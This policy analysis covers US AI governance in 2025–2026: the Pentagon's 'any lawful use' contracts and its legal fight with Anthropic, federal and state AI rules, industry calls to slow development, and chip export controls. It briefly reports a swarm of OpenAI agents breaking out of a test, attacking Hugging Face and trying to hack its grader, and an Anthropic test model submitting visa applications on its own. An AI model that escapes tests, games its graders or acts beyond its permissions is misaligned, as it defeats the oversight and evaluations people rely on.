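The Department of War (2026) had adopted the same approach five months before NSPM-11, in an AI strategy that Hegseth signed on January 9. He ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days, and to use models without usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. He also wanted the newest models in service within 30 days of public release, and made this a main criterion for choosing suppliers. A new board could waive any requirement that wasn't in a statute.

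Hegseth wrote that military AI would be a race for the foreseeable future and that the risks of moving too slowly outweighed "the risks of imperfect alignment". Governments rarely accept less care for the sake of speed so openly. The strategy concerns how fast the military adopts AI, not how fast companies develop it, but it gives companies that want military contracts a reason to hand over each new model quickly.

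The effect of such a clause depends heavily on what counts as lawful. The Pentagon's main limit on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, issued under Obama and revised under Biden in 2023. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and requires senior officials to review some new weapons, but it doesn't ban weapons that select and attack targets on their own. The directive is a policy, not a statute, so a defense secretary can rewrite it, and a use that it restricts today could still be lawful.

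NSPM-11 gave Hegseth until September 3 to update the directive. The department had apparently not published a revision by early December, though it may have issued one without publishing it. Crowell & Moring (2026) expected that the update could radically change the American approach to AI in warfare. Tan (2026) argued for a more modest update in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, and pointed out that people still can't agree on what an autonomous weapon is.

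### How the Anthropic dispute unfolded

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024, while Biden was president. The company's policy for military customers always excluded lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, but it allowed much other work, including foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025, six months into Trump's second term, it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million with both limits still in place.

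The dispute began that autumn, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two limits. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, exchanged draft contract language for three months.

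In January 2026 an Anthropic executive commented to a defence software company on Claude's role in a military operation. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) notes that press reports in the court record identify the operation as the capture of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro. Michael took the remark as a challenge to the military's use of Claude. Amodei later told the department that Anthropic had no objection. The records in the California case don't show what the executive's concern was.

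Hegseth met Amodei on February 24 and called Anthropic's worries "understandable", but said no supplier would have a veto over the department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it. Anthropic refused. On the day of the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with it. Hegseth signed the formal designations on March 3. The next morning, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

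### The arguments on each side

The Pentagon argues mainly that decisions about military use belong to the president, whom voters choose to command the armed forces, and not to Anthropic, which nobody elected. It also argues that commanders need to know before an operation that their software will do what they ask. Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic had offered exceptions to its limits only if the department called in real time to request them. Thayer (2026) made the Pentagon's argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for a think tank aligned with Trump. He accepted that a company may criticize the government and turn down its business, but said that a company supplying critical systems creates uncertainty if it reserves control over lawful military uses.

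Anthropic based its case mainly on what the technology can do. It said Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the possible consequences of a mistake. On surveillance, it argued that "lawful" was too weak a limit because AI can assemble information about Americans in ways existing law wasn't written to address. Amodei said the company was describing how its models fail, not second-guessing military decisions. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

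That offer weakens the Pentagon's case for the designation. A commander who can't rely on Claude has good reason to stop using it, but this doesn't explain why a contractor should lose a supplier for work unrelated to the military. Anthropic's position also has a weakness, because its limits depend on the judgment of the company's managers. They could change their minds or sell to a customer with worse intentions, and the public has no say in either.

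The sides also disagree about what Anthropic's terms allow. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes Michael telling CNBC in November that the terms rule out battlefield management and weapons development. RedState, which is sympathetic to the administration, lists weapons development among the uses Anthropic permitted.

### Two courts and two statutes

Hegseth made the two designations under different laws, so Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. In March, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked one designation and Trump's government-wide ban, as reported in CBS News' *Judge blocks Pentagon from labeling Anthropic AI a "supply chain risk"*. In April, the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, refused to suspend the other designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States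 Department of War*, the judges didn't want to manage how the military obtained vital AI during an active conflict when the harm from leaving the designation in place was financial and fell on one company.

In her final ruling on August 27, Lin found that Anthropic didn't fit the law, which covers the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system. She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism. Much of her evidence came from the government's own conduct. In his memo justifying the designation, Michael complained about Anthropic's hostility "through the press". Hegseth had threatened to treat the company as essential to national security a few days before calling it a danger. The government had also dropped its claim that Anthropic could access models after delivery.

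On September 25, the D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The statute at issue covers "any person" who might "otherwise manipulate" a product so as to disrupt its use. Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned that training Claude to refuse tasks manipulates how it works, whatever the reason, and accepted that Anthropic's motives might be noble. He noted that Claude's restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing work for government users. Lin had looked at one such incident, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and found that the agency was using the ordinary commercial model and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem.

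Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the May hearing, she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

The two readings of "supply chain risk" can both be right, because the statutes use different words. The courts' findings about motive are harder to reconcile. Lin concluded that the government acted because Anthropic criticized it, while the D.C. Circuit concluded that the Pentagon excluded Claude because the company rejected an essential contract term. The findings may differ partly because Lin was also judging Trump's ban on use by all agencies and Hegseth's ban on all business between contractors and Anthropic, which are much harder to explain as procurement decisions.

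The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' work for it, but Lin's permanent injunction still blocks the wider measures. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, reported that the administration opposed the request on November 18. The court doesn't appear to have decided.

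### What other developers did

Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers who had never raised its concerns, and he was largely right. Arroyo (2025) reported in *Hegseth Memo Instructs Defense Dept. to Use Military AI Platform* that GenAI.mil had opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. The Pentagon was also planning to put xAI's Grok on its classified networks. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic.

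The eight companies that agreed to supply AI for classified networks have probably accepted "any lawful use", since Hegseth's strategy required the clause in every AI contract by early July. But their full contracts aren't public, and some companies may have kept limits in another form. OpenAI's deal reportedly included a "safety layer". Amodei called it "safety theater" in a leaked message to his staff, though OpenAI had just taken a customer from his company.

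A limit that only one company keeps affects which company gets paid more than what the military can do. A careful developer faces the same difficulty in formal models of an AI race. If OpenAI and Google had insisted on the same two limits, the Pentagon would have had to compromise or use weaker AI. Some OpenAI and Google employees supported Anthropic in court, but the two companies signed with the Pentagon anyway.

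Refusing the military's terms has become riskier for developers. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* explains that the government could now use a law traditionally aimed at hostile or compromised suppliers against American companies whose restrictions hinder it. Under NSPM-11, those companies could also lose contracts, including subcontracts. A ban would affect many of a developer's other customers too, because they work for the Pentagon and would have to keep its model out of that work.

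It's less clear how much this has cost Anthropic. The company puts its losses in the billions of dollars, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, a Romanian newspaper report drawing on Reuters and Al Jazeera. But it raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November, the most any company had ever raised in a listing. The $200 million agreement was tiny by comparison. A start-up that earned most of its money from defence contractors might not have survived the same treatment.

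It also helped Anthropic to have a model that the government badly wanted. After the talks failed, military users kept relying on Claude during the war with Iran. In April, while the Pentagon was defending its designation in court, news outlets reported that the National Security Agency had started using Mythos, an Anthropic model that is very good at finding security flaws. Michael called Mythos "a separate national security moment". NSPM-11's waivers allow such exceptions. Companies whose models the Pentagon can easily replace therefore have the least power to resist.

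### Would another president have had the same fight?

The main argument for blaming the change of administration is how harshly the government responded. Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, points out that the Pentagon could have ended the relationship through ordinary procurement channels but chose a rarely used security statute. It's hard to picture Biden using social media to threaten a company with criminal consequences, as Trump did. Biden's administration had also written its own list of prohibited uses, so it might have compromised more easily with a company that wanted limits.

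The timing shows that a new president and new rules can't be the whole explanation for the quarrel. Trump had already been president for six months when the Pentagon signed the July 2025 agreement with both limits in it. The quarrel also came before the new rules. NSM-25 was still formally in force throughout the negotiations and the designation, and Trump didn't rescind it until June 2026.

Growing dependence explains the timing better. In 2024 Claude was a new tool, but by early 2026 the military was using it in wartime operations and wanted it available to millions of staff. A limit that hardly mattered in a trial could now affect a campaign. NSM-25 had already noted that private companies held much of the expertise behind advanced AI. Any administration would eventually have asked what happens when one of those companies refuses a military request.

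An episode from Trump's first term partly supports this reading. In 2018, after thousands of employees protested, Google decided not to renew its contract for Project Maven, which then used AI to analyse drone footage. The Pentagon turned to other contractors and didn't declare Google a security risk. Trump was president both times, so his presidency alone doesn't explain the treatment of Anthropic. But the military depended far less on AI in 2018, and James Mattis was defense secretary instead of Hegseth, so greater dependence on AI, the change of advisers, or both could explain the difference.

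Hegseth could punish Anthropic so severely because Google, xAI and OpenAI were ready to replace it. The military's dependence on Anthropic doesn't explain the severity, because customers are usually careful with a supplier they can't do without. Most plausibly, some dispute over terms was coming under any president, and under most it would have ended in a compromise or a lost contract. Trump and Hegseth turned it into a test of whether a company may refuse the military's terms at all.

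A later president could withdraw the designation and replace NSPM-11 without asking Congress. Subsequent administrations could still rely on the D.C. Circuit's reading of the law unless the full court, the Supreme Court or Congress changed it. The "any lawful use" clauses would also stay in force until the parties renegotiated them. Under these clauses, each new administration gets the companies' models on terms that its own lawyers interpret, so the choice of president matters more for how the military uses AI.

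## Domestic AI rules and developers' willingness to slow down

A company that spends two extra months testing a model loses sales, and its rivals may overtake it. As in Gan's race model, a law that slows every competitor equally removes the risk of being overtaken, but a voluntary standard does not.

A new president could therefore make companies more or less willing to slow down by adding or removing a binding rule. But no US president has limited how fast companies may develop AI. The rule Trump abolished after returning to office in January 2025 was a reporting requirement, and since then he has relied mostly on voluntary promises.

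### Lawsuits, antitrust and government contracts

Developers also have to consider lawsuits. If a model helps a criminal shut down a hospital's computers, the victims can sue the developer, mostly under state law, which no president controls. Every company that sells in the United States faces this risk, so it works a little like a rule that applies to all of them. But victims can sue only after they are harmed, a company can't pay more than it owns, and a developer close to winning an enormous market may decide to accept the risk.

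Trump's officials emphasize liability. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, argued that existing consumer-protection and product-liability laws can deal with harm from AI, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Dario Amodei of Anthropic thinks liability is necessary but too weak on its own. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him as also wanting regulation that doesn't shield companies from lawsuits merely because they comply with it.

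American antitrust law can make it risky for AI developers to slow down together. It restricts agreements between rivals to limit what they sell, and a pact between OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to delay their models could look like one. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calls some forms of coordination "legally challenging" and says they would need government support. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption a ruse and propose other ways to organize safety talks. A president can help without an exemption, because the Justice Department can tell companies in advance that it doesn't plan to challenge a particular agreement. But states and private plaintiffs could still sue, and the next administration could change its mind, so only Congress could give companies lasting protection.

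The US government also influences AI developers through what it buys. Under Trump, it has used its purchases to favour speed and fewer restrictions. For example, the Pentagon asked for new models within 30 days of their release. Another president could refuse to buy models that outside auditors hadn't checked. That would reward caution without a new law, though only among companies that want to sell to the government.

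### Federal rules under two presidents

| Date | Measure | What it asks of developers | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Biden's executive order | Report large training runs, security measures and safety-test results | Yes |
| January 2025 | Trump's revocation of that order | Nothing | No |
| July 2025 | AI Action Plan | Meet a standard of "objective truth" when selling advanced models to the government | Only for government suppliers |
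| December 2025 | Order against state AI laws | Nothing | No |
| June 2026 | Order on assessing models | Give the government up to 30 days' early access | No |
| September 2026 | White House Accord | Set up internal controls, audits and board oversight | No |

Biden also started with promises from companies, seven of which told him in July 2023 that they would let outsiders test their models' security before release. That October, his *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* set out eight principles, the first of which called for standardized evaluations of AI systems. The binding part applied to companies training a model with more than 10^26 calculations, a threshold that no model was publicly known to have reached. These companies had to tell the Commerce Department about the training, how they protected the model from theft, and what their safety tests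 found. The order didn't stop them from releasing a model with alarming test results.

Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, as Lewis Brisbois' *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity* (2026) notes. Three days later he signed another order, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*, telling officials to review everything agencies had done under the revoked one. The immediate effect on racing was probably small. Companies had been reporting to the government and not to each other, so the reports gave them no reassurance that their rivals were being careful. The government lost more, because the reports would have given it more warning of a dangerous model.

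The AI Action Plan contained more than 90 federal actions to speed up innovation, build infrastructure and strengthen the country's position abroad, according to Skadden's *White House Releases AI Action Plan* (2025). Its "objective truth" condition was about ideological bias, so a company could meet it without doing more to prevent cyberattacks or loss of control.

In December 2025, Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify the "onerous" ones. Mondaq's *President Trump Issues Executive Order On "Ensuring A National Policy Framework"* explains that states with such laws could lose some federal broadband money. The order also started a process that could lead the Federal Communications Commission to adopt a national disclosure standard that overrides state ones. Pillsbury (2026) reported that the Justice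 Department later joined a lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination.

State laws contain the nearest thing to a common safety rule for AI developers. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. All the leading American developers do business in California, so none gains an advantage over the others by ignoring the law. But each company writes its own framework. thezvi points out that Anthropic wrote one document for SB 53 alongside its existing safety policy, and reads this as a sign that companies can give the state one version and keep another "for real".

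The June 2026 order was Trump's first large step back toward testing, though its opening section still praises his administration for "slashing the bureaucratic constraints" that Biden had imposed (White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*). That spring, Anthropic's Mythos had found thousands of unknown security flaws in widely used software. The order told the National Security Agency and other agencies to develop a classified test of models' cyber skills, which determines which models the order's testing scheme covers. The order also states that nothing in the relevant section authorizes mandatory licensing (A&O Shearman's *Trump administration issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity*), and a developer that declines to take part breaks no rule.

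Refusing to give the government access to frontier models could still be unwise for a company. A policy analyst at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that the arrangement could "open the door to potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration (Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*). The same month, the administration raised security concerns about two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and had the company temporarily stop offering them outside the United States, according to ASCII.jp's *OpenAIやAnthropicトップが異例の「AI減速」支持 トランプ氏は拒否、中国との競争を優先* (2026). The government can therefore slow down a single company without a general rule, but doing so gives that company's rivals a reason to hurry and take its customers.

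### The Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. They promised internal controls on their most advanced models, a team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor, and a board committee to oversee all of it. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no new regulatory requirements (Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord doesn't appoint a common auditor or specify a single way of testing. Two companies could therefore keep the same promises while doing very different amounts of work.

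The accord at first had no dates. After meeting with officials on December 3, the companies agreed to form their internal teams, hire auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by December 31. They're due to have minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027, and aim to hold a board committee meeting by then. Among other things, the controls should "ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). But Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

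A company that breaks its promises might still face federal action. The Federal Trade Commission can act against businesses that deceive their customers, and a false public statement about safety might qualify. But the company would be punished for misleading people, not for developing AI too fast, so it would be much harder for the commission to act against a company that openly withdrew from the accord.

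On October 4, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a group of officials who coordinate federal AI policy (Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026)). Jay Clayton chairs it, and his vice chairs are Emil Michael, who had led the Pentagon's negotiations with Anthropic; Andrew Ferguson, who runs the Federal Trade Commission; and Scott Kupor, the government's personnel director. Trump linked the group to the accord, but the administration hadn't given it any role in enforcing the pledge when Trump announced the group, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?*.

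The Super Intelligence Force adopted a charter on October 15 that gave it until mid-February 2027 to recommend how the government should handle AI. It asked the president's science advisers for a report on risks and didn't discuss new laws. That week, after an Anthropic test model had submitted visa applications, its leaders also warned companies that "delayed notification" of incidents "will not be tolerated", but they didn't name a penalty (Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

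Michael is now building a system for companies to report breaches, hacks and other problems, less than two years after Trump ended Biden's reporting system. Reports under Biden covered what companies were training and what their tests had found, while the new ones mostly cover things that have already gone wrong. Kupor also said officials wouldn't "just sit around and wait" for companies to vouch for their own safety work, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. More capable models and a series of incidents seem to have pushed Trump, who dislikes regulation, partway back toward Biden's approach.

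### The call to slow down

On September 12, 2026, Amodei called for companies to improve AI more slowly. One reason he gave was that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was increasingly helping build its successors. The other was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test that summer, attacked the software-sharing site Hugging Face and tried to hack the system grading them. Amodei worried that a similar swarm could take over the internet within six to 12 months.

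Amodei's plan starts with outside evaluators who have nearly the same access as employees, a step Anthropic said it would take alone. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of unchecked progress, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He didn't ask anyone to stop training models. In 2023, he had seen little point in a pause, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. When he proposed the plan, he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

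Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier" and promised similar access for evaluators. Musk wrote that "Dario is right". More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition asking the US government to help slow automated AI development, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree* (2026). But Musk soon added that research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could hold back what they developed (Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*).

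Trump rejected the CEOs' call for an AI slowdown within two days (Stanciuc 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). "Whoever wins AI, wins," he said, and he called fears about AI a hoax in a phone call with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who also thinks they are overblown. *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*, in the New Indian Express, connects Trump's remark to a model by Roussel and colleagues, in which states have less reason to agree on a pause when they expect the winner to take everything.

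David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said he supported any company that slowed down because its unreleased models were frightening, but told the companies to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission" (The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*). He also thought they were partly worried about being sued. Sacks is right that no law stops a single company from waiting, but Amodei wanted regulation because it covers "even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily" (quoted in The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*).

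### What companies did without a common rule

Anthropic did slow down a little. On November 30, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) described voluntary steps beyond the use of evaluators. Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data, by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. It had also paused general releases of new frontier models until it got better at detecting misuse. Amodei called the six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026)).

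Anthropic now waits 14 days before it lets a newly trained frontier model work on future models, except for safety research. This is good evidence that a developer can show restraint under a president who opposes it. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reported that Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, wants Congress to make every company wait 60 to 90 days, which is four to six times as long. The difference is evidence of how much further a developer might go under a common rule, but it is only a rough guide because Amodei may be asking for more than he expects to get.

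Google DeepMind's chief, Demis Hassabis, supported a slowdown in September, but Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18, according to Freedom Bunker. Google may have finished training some of them before September, and releasing a model isn't the same as starting work on a more powerful one. But customers can buy Google's released models while Anthropic holds its own back, so waiting puts Anthropic at some commercial disadvantage whatever Google does in its laboratories.

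Some critics thought even Amodei's proposed law was too weak. Democratic congressman Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for people to control. Amodei argues that a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian countries might then build such systems first.

### Spending and releases under Biden and Trump

If presidents set the pace, spending and releases should have changed direction when Trump returned. Stanford HAI's annual reports give these figures for the United States:

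| Year | President | Private investment in AI | Notable new models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Biden | $67.2 billion | 61 |
| 2024 | Biden | $109.1 billion | 40 |
| 2025 | Trump, from January 20 | $285.9 billion | 50 |

Investment was already growing quickly under Biden, rising by 62% in 2024. His reporting order was in force all that year, so it can't have deterred investors much. Growth rose to 162% in 2025. Trump's promises of light regulation may have contributed, but so might better models and fear of missing out. The number of notable models fell under Biden and partly recovered under Trump, with no clear break. This count doesn't reflect how powerful the models are, so it is a poor measure of the speed of development.

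The acceleration that worried Amodei is harder to attribute to a president. It began around the summer of 2026, in the middle of Trump's term, and Amodei attributes it mainly to AI helping to build AI. Companies also have a lot to gain from going faster. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares while Amodei, its chief executive, called for a slowdown, and Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the company was advertising a potential market of $30 trillion. xAI had raised $20 billion to speed up its work (Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*). Quartz reported that Amodei had called the money at stake a "trap" in an earlier essay.

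These figures are good evidence that commercial competition can keep AI moving fast under either party. Neither president tried a binding limit, though, so the figures don't show that politics is irrelevant. Seat belt requirements changed cars even though car makers competed hard before and after them. A president who got a binding limit on the speed of AI development through Congress might have a large effect on companies that were barely affected by the change from Biden to Trump.

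### How companies influence presidents

Companies also influence presidents. While the Trump administration was preparing its AI Action Plan in March 2025, OpenAI warned it that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030". Google told it that policy decisions would determine the outcome of a global competition. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* quotes both as arguments against regulation. Four months later, the administration published a plan built around winning that competition. Trump hardly needed persuading, though, so the companies may not have changed his views.

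*Mutually Assured Deregulation*, by Gilad Abiri, argues that the case for deregulating to win an AI race fails even if there is a race. That case assumes that deregulation produces a lasting lead, but the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two percent in 13 months. It also assumes that rules slow companies down a lot, although clear rules can make investment less risky. Abiri cites several scholars who go further and dispute the story of a race itself, including Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh in the 2025 paper *The Most Dangerous Fiction*.

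Companies also adjust their message to whoever is in power. In 2023, AI companies described themselves as "pro-regulation", but by 2025 OpenAI was proposing that any federal requirements be voluntary (Brennan, Kak and Myers West, 2025, *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium*). Commercial competition was fierce in both years, so the change of administration better explains the difference. This suggests that a president can affect what companies lobby for as well as what they get.

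The June 2026 order shows how effective lobbying can be. An early draft would have made government review mandatory. By May the draft made review voluntary, lasting up to 90 days, and Trump postponed signing it even though the White House had invited leading executives to the ceremony (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). Some in the industry wanted the review cut to 14 days, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), and the final version allowed 30. Politico called this the industry's "latest victory" against heavier oversight (quoted in Semafor, 2026, *Trump signs AI order after delay*). Two trade groups then welcomed the voluntary approach (DeCesare, 2026, *What Trump’s Frontier Models EO & AI National Security Memo Mean*).

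Companies don't always get the AI policy they want. In 2025 the US Chamber of Commerce backed a ten-year ban on state AI laws on behalf of hundreds of businesses. The House passed it, but the Republican-led Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. Amodei had called the ban "too blunt" and warned that companies might stop publishing safety information voluntarily as models became more powerful and the companies' incentives changed (CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'*). In September 2026, several of the industry's best-known leaders asked Trump for a slowdown, and he turned them down. Companies seem to have much more influence over him when they want less regulation. But the accord he signed that month included outside evaluators, the first step in Amodei's plan.

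Sacks and The American Conservative suspect that Anthropic wants rules to protect itself from smaller rivals. The suspicion is reasonable because large companies can afford lawyers and auditors that start-ups can't. Anthropic's June 2026 proposal partly addresses it. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the rules would apply only to developers that train very large models and also either earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. New start-ups would be exempt, but a growing challenger could still face heavy costs just as it became able to compete.

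### What a Democratic Congress can change

Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027, so they will chair the committees, schedule hearings and be able to subpoena documents and witnesses. National Law Review (2026) reported that the leading Democrats on House committees have already asked five developers to tell Congress about safety incidents within 48 hours of detecting them. Once they hold the chairs, they can subpoena records from a company that refuses. Hearings can uncover evidence that customers, state prosecutors and people suing the company can use, although they can't set the pace of its AI development.

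A Democratic majority can also block bills that Trump wants. The most important is probably a bill to override state AI rules, since his orders alone can't override them. A bipartisan draft from June 2026 would have temporarily overridden some of these rules. Most Democratic proposals would instead let states go further than federal law.

Passing a binding rule is much harder. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. Trump's term runs until January 2029, and his administration has opposed binding safety requirements. Democrats also disagree about what they want. Maria Cantwell, who is in line to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, favours enforceable federal standards, independent audits before release and mandatory incident reports. Others prefer licences, taxes or charters like those banks need.

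Cantwell's plan would turn several of the accord's promises into law. Companies have already agreed to hire auditors, so an audit requirement might meet less resistance than a limit on how fast they develop AI, and the accord says that "it may make sense to codify these steps" (The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026)). Supporters could attach the requirement to the annual defence bill, which Trump would find awkward to veto. The requirement would make careful companies less afraid that rivals will get ahead by skipping audits, but they could still race as fast as the auditors allowed.

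The federal government probably won't limit the pace of AI development unless there is a serious accident or Trump changes his view. In an October survey, 66% of registered voters wanted more regulation of AI, and the Republicans' losses in November give the party a reason to reconsider its position on regulation. State rules will remain the main binding safety requirements on developers until Congress and the president agree on a law.

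## Chip export controls and how China has responded

American safety rules have little effect on Chinese developers such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. Washington slows them mainly by limiting what they can buy, above all AI chips. Training a leading model takes thousands of these chips, and developers need more to run experiments and serve customers. Nvidia designs most of the best ones, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, and TSMC relies on machines from ASML in the Netherlands. All three companies use American technology, so US rules can apply to sales that never pass through the United States.

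### What denying chips does to a race

A developer with fewer chips trains smaller models and tries fewer ideas, so its rival's lead grows and the front runner can take more care. Denying chips to China may also speed up American developers. In Transformer's *What the GAIN AI Act could mean for chip exports*, Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies argued that since 2022 buyers have wanted far more Nvidia chips than TSMC could make. Every chip sold to China would therefore have meant one fewer for another customer, usually an American one. Nvidia denies there is a shortage, though its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had recently said that "everything is sold out".

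Controls take time to work because China keeps the chips it already has. DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 2024 on about 2,000 Nvidia H800s, which President Biden had banned in 2023. Nvidia had designed the H800 to stay just inside Biden's 2022 limits. One president's chip policy can affect Chinese models released under the next, so it is risky to compare administrations by how far China is behind the United States.

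Critics of the controls argue that they give China a reason to hurry. A country that can't count on foreign chips will stockpile them, smuggle them and build its own industry. Fair Observer's *How the GAIN AI Act Could Hand the AI Hardware Race*, an opinion article, cites Huawei's Ascend 910C, which began shipping in large numbers in 2025, and new processors from Baidu. American restrictions guarantee these companies customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia.

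That is probably right about the long run, but for now China has fewer chips than it would have under free trade. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. By the end of the year, Chinese companies had ordered more than two million Nvidia H200 chips, according to a Reuters report cited in FOX Business' *Trump administration greenlights Nvidia AI chip exports to China* (2026).

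Export controls can widen the US lead in AI, but they can also increase hostility by convincing Chinese leaders that the United States intends to hold their country down, whatever its stated reasons.

### From Huawei to the diffusion rule

The first Trump administration targeted individual companies. In April 2018 it banned American firms from supplying ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, but lifted the ban within three months, after Xi Jinping asked Trump for help. It restricted sales to Huawei in 2019, and in 2020 extended those restrictions to chips that foreign factories made with American technology. It also pressed the Dutch government to keep ASML's most advanced machines out of China.

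In October 2022 Biden moved from restricting particular companies to restricting China as a whole, with a rule covering all chips above certain performance limits and the tools for making them. Friedland's *What a Second Trump Term Means for AI Policy* (2024) treats this as part of a trend that began under Trump. A year later Biden extended the controls to more chips and more countries, and restricted 13 entities in two Chinese chip-design groups (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*). He also required licences for sales to the foreign branches of Chinese companies.

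Biden's last big step was the "diffusion rule" of January 2025, issued a week before he left office. It extended chip export licensing to most of the world, with few limits for close allies and caps for many other countries. It also introduced controls on the weights (learned numbers) of closed models trained with at least 10^26 calculations (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*).

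Trump's officials announced in May 2025 that they would not enforce the diffusion rule. This was a clear reversal by a new president, but it mostly affected countries other than China. The 2023 licence requirement for Chinese companies abroad stayed in force, and the Commerce Department reminded exporters of it in May 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026).

### Trump's reversals

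In November 2024 Friedland thought Trump was unlikely to roll back the 2022 controls, partly because he had chosen China hawks such as Marco Rubio for senior posts. This still looked right in April 2025, when the administration restricted the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to fit Biden's 2023 limits. But in July, after lobbying by Huang, Trump let the sales resume, and in August he announced that the government would take 15% of the revenue.

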